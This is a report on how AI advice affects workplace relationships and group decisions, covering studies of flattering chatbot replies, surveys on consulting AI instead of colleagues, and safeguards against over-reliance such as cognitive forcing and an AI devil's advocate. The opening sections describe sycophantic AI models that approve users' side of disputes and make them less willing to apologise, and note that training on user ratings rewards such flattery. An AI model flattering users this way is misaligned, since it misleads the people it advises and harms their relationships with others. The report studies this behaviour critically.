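| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The figures compare approving with disapproving replies, in points on a seven-point scale. Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

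An October 2025 version of the paper reports 1,604 participants because it doesn't include the experiment on human and AI labels. In that experiment, which matters for workplaces that rely on labelling, people rated a reply as less trustworthy when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

One likely reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Tom would come away with a clearer account of his own reasons but no better idea of Marta's. People who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected, and participants often called the flattering models "fair" or "honest".

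Real conflicts are the closest of the three to office life, and they showed the smallest effect on repair, about 10%. That effect is also harder to call bad, because readers had agreed that the person in the imagined disputes was wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and it would be wrong for a chatbot to talk an employee into apologising to a colleague who bullies her.

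The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference could therefore have arisen because disapproving AI made people more conciliatory, rather than because flattering AI made them less so. Cheng and colleagues mainly measured people's intentions after a single exchange. They did not check whether anyone later apologised, or ask the other person in the conflict whether trust had suffered.

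Many disputes end because one person makes the first move, so the effects could compound if both sides consult a flattering system. If the figures from the letters applied to Tom and Marta independently, the chance that neither would apologise would be 6% (0.25 × 0.25) with disapproving advice and 25% with flattering advice. This is only an illustration, since real colleagues respond to each other.

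A newer model may flatter less than those in the study, but better general ability would not guarantee that. Participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the system that gave them again, so a company that trains its model on users' ratings has an incentive to keep some of the flattery.

### Asking an AI system instead of a colleague

Tom might once have asked another colleague about the argument, and she might have told him that Marta had been working every weekend. According to a widely reported figure from the summer of 2026, 74% of regular AI users ask a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague.

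FM Magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports on a June and July survey of more than 22,000 employees in ten regions by MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. 59% said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often, 48% reported fewer spontaneous conversations, and 43% found their colleagues harder to read professionally. MyIQ says the findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships".

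*Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another headline from that July, that workers were 17 times more likely to ask AI an obvious question than to ask their manager. The ratio alone doesn't show how common either choice was. It would be the same if 17% asked AI and 1% asked their manager, or if 85% and 5% did.

Other surveys suggest that the change is smaller, or at least less even. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults in the United States in July 2026, using a panel recruited from a random sample of addresses. One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had once given to a coworker or contractor. This is the most representative of the samples, though handing over a task is a much bigger step than asking a question.

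When people ask their colleagues fewer questions, the reasons they give mostly suggest that they are only interrupting them less, not that they trust them less. According to Newser, Microsoft's 2025 survey of 31,000 workers found that 42% of those who chose AI over a colleague did so because it was always available, and 30% because of its speed and quality. Only 17% mentioned that it did not judge them, and 8% wanted to avoid sharing credit.

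Asking a colleague a question is a small act of trust, because it shows them what one does not know. MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey by Clutch, a marketplace for business services, in which 76% of 669 regular AI users had asked AI something they were too embarrassed to ask a person. Some of them might otherwise have asked nobody, and in those cases AI did not replace a question to a colleague. Being able to ask AI is a clear benefit for a newcomer who is afraid of looking incompetent, even if the fear remains.

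Survey findings on relationships between colleagues are mixed. In Clutch's survey, 57% said AI had created silos in their team, yet 91% said their relationships with colleagues were as good as before or better. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. Some said junior staff brought fewer questions to senior staff, while about half of those interviewed had noticed no change in how their team worked together. Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* quotes one engineer who liked working with people and found it "sad that I 'need' them less now".

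A survey by Gensler, which designs offices, suggests the opposite. Workplace Insight's *AI users report stronger workplace connections, according to Gensler survey* says that the heaviest AI users spent 37% of their week working alone, compared with 42% for other employees, and reported stronger team relationships. The heaviest users may already have had more sociable or more senior jobs. Neither these results nor the good mood of the pairs who used AI at Procter & Gamble measures whether people trust each other.

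All these figures also measure self-reported changes. MindLounge found no study that counted messages and conversations inside a company before and after it adopted AI, although Microsoft made this comparison for the move to remote work, with 61,182 employees. The closest was a 2024 working paper on open-source programmers, who shifted towards working alone after getting an AI coding assistant.

Even a full count of questions would need to separate them by type. Marta is interrupted less if Tom stops asking her how to freeze the top row of a spreadsheet, but if he stops asking whether his proposal is any good, he may no longer value her judgement or feel safe showing her unfinished work. So although MyIQ's figure on second opinions is lower than its headline figure, it is more worrying.

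The small questions matter most between people who do not know each other yet. When Marta answers one patiently, Tom gets some evidence that she knows the software and is willing to help. In MyIQ's survey, 38% said that newer workers now had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships. After a month, a new employee who has taken every small question to a chatbot may trust her colleagues as much as anyone else would, but she will have little evidence to help her decide which of them to tell about a serious mistake.

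## Which safeguards keep people thinking and talking

Safeguards against over-reliance usually give people more work, and those against embarrassment usually hide something from the group. A team that adopted all of them could end up with slow meetings in which nobody knows what the AI system has told anyone else. It makes more sense for a team to choose safeguards based on the harm it most wants to prevent.

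### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may use a checklist or pause before making a diagnosis. It is meant to keep people from following wrong advice without examining it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that didn't show an AI system's suggestion immediately. The 199 crowdworkers in the study looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. The simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they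 clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI system.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI system when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions but did not make them more accurate overall. Judging from the averages, they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the suggestion was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. This loss offset most of the gain from resisting wrong suggestions. When the system was wrong, they also did far worse than people who had no AI system. The fall in over-reliance (from 30% to 26%) was not significant when the scoring included the choice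 of substitute.

The three versions did not differ detectably, so this experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. In a team, though, answering first has the advantage of leaving a record of what each person thought before seeing the AI system's answer.

Later research has moved from single answers to longer AI output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for jobs such as tidying meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. One group then had to say what one step assumed, and another had to say what would happen if the most critical step changed or failed. A third group did both, and the rest went straight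 to a final rating.

People who looked for assumptions over-relied least, but the difference was significant only in comparison with people who answered the what-if question. Neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question. According to the abstract, however, asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In one of the paper's statistical models, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a team that chose by popularity would have picked the question with more over-reliance.

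### A devil's advocate

People who play devil's advocate often sound unconvincing because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying the group. An AI system has no standing in the group to lose, so it could take on this role to counter both uncritical acceptance of AI advice and premature agreement among colleagues.

After their COMPAS experiment found more over-reliance in groups than in individuals, Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested a devil's advocate as a remedy. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a private prediction, saw the recommendation of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text, and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

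The researchers deliberately made RiskComp give poor advice by removing Black defendants with few earlier offences from its training data. It was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment's pool of cases, compared with 62.5% of the others.

GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, played devil's advocate in four ways. It argued against either RiskComp or the group's initial majority, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Before replying, it classified each message as analysis, a question or neither. If a message contained analysis that agreed with the view GPT-3.5 was arguing against, it challenged the reasoning in a sentence or two.

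| Devil's advocate | Groups | Accuracy compared with groups that had none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| Criticises RiskComp at the start | 28 | No significant difference |
| Criticises the majority at the start | 23 | No significant difference |
| Challenges RiskComp throughout | 28 | Higher (p = 0.047) |
| Challenges the majority throughout | 17 | No significant difference |

The one improvement only just reached the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If none of the four designs worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be nearly one in five. No design significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. The improvement came mainly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data, rather than from the defendants RiskComp was most often wrong about.

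Groups whose devil's advocate kept challenging RiskComp typed about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 4.41. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument caused discomfort. Or the challenges may have exposed weak reasoning, in which case the lower ratings were partly deserved. Either way, a team could make better decisions and its members could still think less of each other.

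Some groups stopped listening to GPT-3.5 as a devil's advocate when its output was repetitive or included questions that nobody had the facts to answer. One person wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A late-2026 model would produce better arguments, but when an adviser objects to every recommendation, people can't tell from the mere fact of an objection whether a recommendation is bad. They have to judge the content of each objection, which is difficult when they know little about the case.

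Later experiments have not isolated how an AI devil's advocate affects decisions. The GPT-5 facilitator that improved hiring choices mixed devil's advocate messages with summaries and nudges. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested counterarguments from GPT-4o in 12 groups set up like those in the experiment on dissenting juniors. Juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 out of 7, while psychological safety did not change significantly. The study did not measure how good the decisions were.

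### Showing more of the AI system's reasoning

Many designers hope that people will catch an AI system's errors if they can see how it reached its answer. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, from its photographs, its specifications, and both together. The verdict based on both was right for 75% of the cars. Each participant saw one of four displays.

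| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Combined verdict and the two separate ones | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Combined verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All three verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People made more correct decisions with the fullest display because they agreed with GPT-5.1 more often, and it was usually right. They got no better at spotting its mistakes. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, more than the average for any display.

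Showing the separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. For those cars, participants overrode wrong advice less often when they saw the verdicts, 25% of the time instead of 37.5%. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that GPT-5.1 was right equally often whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model.

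*AI Knows Best?* similarly found that wrong suggestions about tutoring misled people whether they came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. With labels alone, tutors went wrong in 66% of such cases and crowdworkers in 75.5%, so expertise helped only a little. By contrast, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and identifies situations where explanations reduce over-reliance. If that is right, an explanation should make checking easier. For a claim about a supplier's cancellation terms, a link to the contract clause would be more useful than three paragraphs on why the terms are fair.

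### Staging prompts and fading them out

Daily prompts for deep reflection soon become tiresome, so they can be staged, with easy questions first and demanding ones later. Sakib and colleagues did this in ReflectEd, the seven-day study of students making posters in pairs. On the first day, students summarised their meeting and progress. On the third, they explained what had been hard, and on the fifth, they compared their progress with the day before. Only the deeper group had a session on the sixth day, when students were asked what they would do differently and which task they would finish next.

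The deeper group completed a smaller share of its reflections, but it had four to do instead of three, so it did not reflect less overall. At the reported rates, its members completed about 3.2 reflections each and spent about 12 minutes in total, compared with 2.9 reflections and 9 minutes in the regular group. They also felt better prepared for the final meeting (4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.84). These results suggest a schedule to try, but with so few students and no unprompted group, they cannot show that it works better than giving no prompts.

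Fading means gradually reducing the system's prompts so that people take over the questioning. It is meant to keep them from losing the habit of starting to reflect. A team might get a specific question each week for a month, then only "What should we be asking?", and then nothing. ReflectEd did not test fading, since its questions became more demanding over the week. The case for fading rests on the reasonable idea that people learn to ask questions by having to think of them.

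### Thinking together before asking AI

Teachers have tried putting group discussion before and between uses of AI, so that students do not simply build on its first answer. Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, describe two engineering courses at Qatar University that did this over two 50-minute classes:

1. Students thought about the topic alone, then wrote questions in pairs.
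2. Groups of four or five sorted the questions and picked the most interesting.
3. Each group asked an AI system to summarise several perspectives on one question.
4. The group drew a diagram running from technical facts to human consequences.
5. It asked the AI system what the diagram had left out.
6. The class compared results, and each student wrote about how the AI system had changed the group's thinking.

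Of the 140 students who answered a survey, 50% preferred group work with AI, 29% AI alone, 16% studying alone and 4% group work without AI. Habit seems to matter, since 44% preferred AI alone in the course where students already had a custom chatbot, compared with 15% in the other course.

According to the abstract, the timing of AI use significantly affected learning outcomes, but the study did not measure learning or vary the timing. When asked whether timing mattered, 90% of the students said it did at least sometimes. The sequence is a sensible lesson plan, and its final step, asking the AI system what is missing, would also suit a work team. Whether the sequence protects anyone's thinking remains untested.

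### Private prompts and user control

Sending AI prompts privately keeps people from being corrected in public, and letting users control the prompts helps them avoid unwanted interruptions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, private messages improved decisions as much as shared ones, although participants found the shared facilitator more usable.

The simplest form of control is to show advice only on request, as one of the meal-planning designs did. How often people request it depends on what they have to lose. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants requested advice much less often when money was at stake. This was sensible because the AI system was nearly always wrong, but with a reliable one they would have missed useful help.

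Someone must also decide how much support each person gets. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that withholding advice may help a novice learn but feel tedious to an expert. A system could adapt to each person, but it would then have to assess their competence, which takes some control away from them. In a team, adapting this way could also embarrass the person who gets the most questions.

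### Effort helps only if people keep making it

An easy safeguard can prevent more errors than a demanding one if people complete it more often. Suppose a demanding safeguard, if always completed, would prevent 16 errors in every 100 cases of wrong advice, the improvement that forcing achieved with the meals. If people complete it only 30% of the time, it prevents about 5. An easier safeguard that would prevent only 6, but that people complete 95% of the time, prevents slightly more.

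In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, one expert says that users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, but that professionals in high-stakes work may accept them. The article also says that participants in the meal experiment disliked cognitive forcing. They found it more complex, but their wish to use the system often was only slightly lower (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference was not significant. However, fifteen minutes of choosing ingredients is a weak test of patience, because resentment in a real team could take weeks to build up.

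de Jong expects people to get used to repeated prompts and answer without thinking, as they do with security warnings. Employers who measure speed also have a reason to prefer tools without the extra steps. An earlier experiment that de Jong cites found that people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI system. If so, the safeguard is weakest on the hardest problems.

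Safeguards are less worthwhile when the AI system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to prevent. If five people each spend three minutes writing down a first answer, 100 decisions take 25 hours of their time. With an AI system that is wrong 25 times in 100, a 16-point cut in over-reliance prevents four errors, at about 6 hours each. With one that is wrong 5 times in 100, it prevents 0.8 errors, at about 31 hours each. Spending 31 hours to prevent an error is worthwhile if the error would harm patients, but not if it would only affect which biscuits are served. Teams should therefore save demanding safeguards for a few decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Using them less often also gives people less reason to start skipping them.

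### What private prompts hide from the group

Suppose five people at a clinic are choosing a system for booking appointments. An AI system privately prompts three of them to consider the cost of transferring patient records. When all three raise it, the other two cannot tell that the concern came from a single source. A private prompt can also make someone drop a good question without colleagues noticing, as in Lena's case.

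Making every prompt public would solve this but bring back the embarrassment. A reasonable compromise is to separate prompts about behaviour from prompts about the decision. A message telling someone that she has spoken for half the meeting can stay private, while one about transfer costs should go to everyone. Some prompts concern both, such as the message calling Lena's question off-topic. In those cases, the system could post the question in the shared chat without naming the person who received the prompt, although people in a small meeting might guess.

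Teams could also ask members to say when AI has influenced their view. People who admit using AI tend to lose some trust, so relying on members to volunteer this would penalise the most honest. If the chair asks everyone in turn, nobody stands out just for answering. No experiment described here tests either arrangement.

### A one-hour decision meeting

The clinic could combine these safeguards in the following meeting. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the timings are a matter of judgement.

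| Minutes | What the team does | Grounds for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The chair states the decision, the budget and the deadline. | Weak evidence. Few of the real meetings in the Microsoft study had a stated goal, but the study did not test whether stating one improves decisions. |
| 5–10 | Everyone privately writes down a choice, a reason and any fact the others may lack. "I don't know" is a valid choice. | Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. Allowing "I don't know" is judgement alone. |
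| 10–22 | Members read out their facts before stating preferences, starting with the most junior. An AI facilitator may ask quiet members what they know. | Mixed evidence. Facilitation improved decisions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* but not across the 281 groups in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. The speaking order is judgement alone. |
| 22–27 | The AI system shows everyone one recommendation, with links to contracts and price lists. | Mishra and colleagues found that agreeing verdicts made people less likely to override wrong advice. The links are judgement alone. |
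| 27–37 | The AI system argues against its own recommendation and replies to the discussion. The group names one thing the recommendation assumes. | Weak evidence from Chiang and colleagues for the challenge, and from Ghosh and colleagues for the question about assumptions. |
| 37–45 | Two named people each check a claim that could reverse the decision, without using AI. | Judgement, with indirect support from the flight simulations, where people who felt responsible made fewer errors but the word "Verify" did nothing. |
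| 45–49 | Everyone says in turn whether any private use of AI changed their view. | Judgement alone. |
| 49–56 | Members vote privately, discuss any split and decide. | Judgement alone. |
| 56–60 | Someone records the first choices, the AI system's recommendation, the decision and a date to review it. | Judgement alone. |

At the clinic, the receptionist writes that a third of patients still book by phone, a fact that isn't in any file. The AI system recommends the cheapest product. When the group asks what this recommendation assumes, someone suggests that patients will book online. One of the two checkers opens the price list and finds a charge for every phone booking. Together, the receptionist's fact and this charge show that the cheapest product would be the most expensive in practice.

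The final record contains everything the clinic needs to calculate the newer measure of over-reliance. Once the clinic knows how several such decisions turned out, it can see whether members tend to abandon good first choices for bad advice. The clinic will need more than a handful of meetings to learn much, because a strong AI system rarely gives bad advice.

An hour with five people takes five hours of work, so the clinic should not do this for minor decisions such as choosing a printer. If it has only half an hour, it should keep the private first answers, the sharing of facts and the check by named people. The best step to drop is the AI system's argument against itself, because it takes ten minutes, the evidence for it is weak, and it may lower colleagues' opinions of one another.
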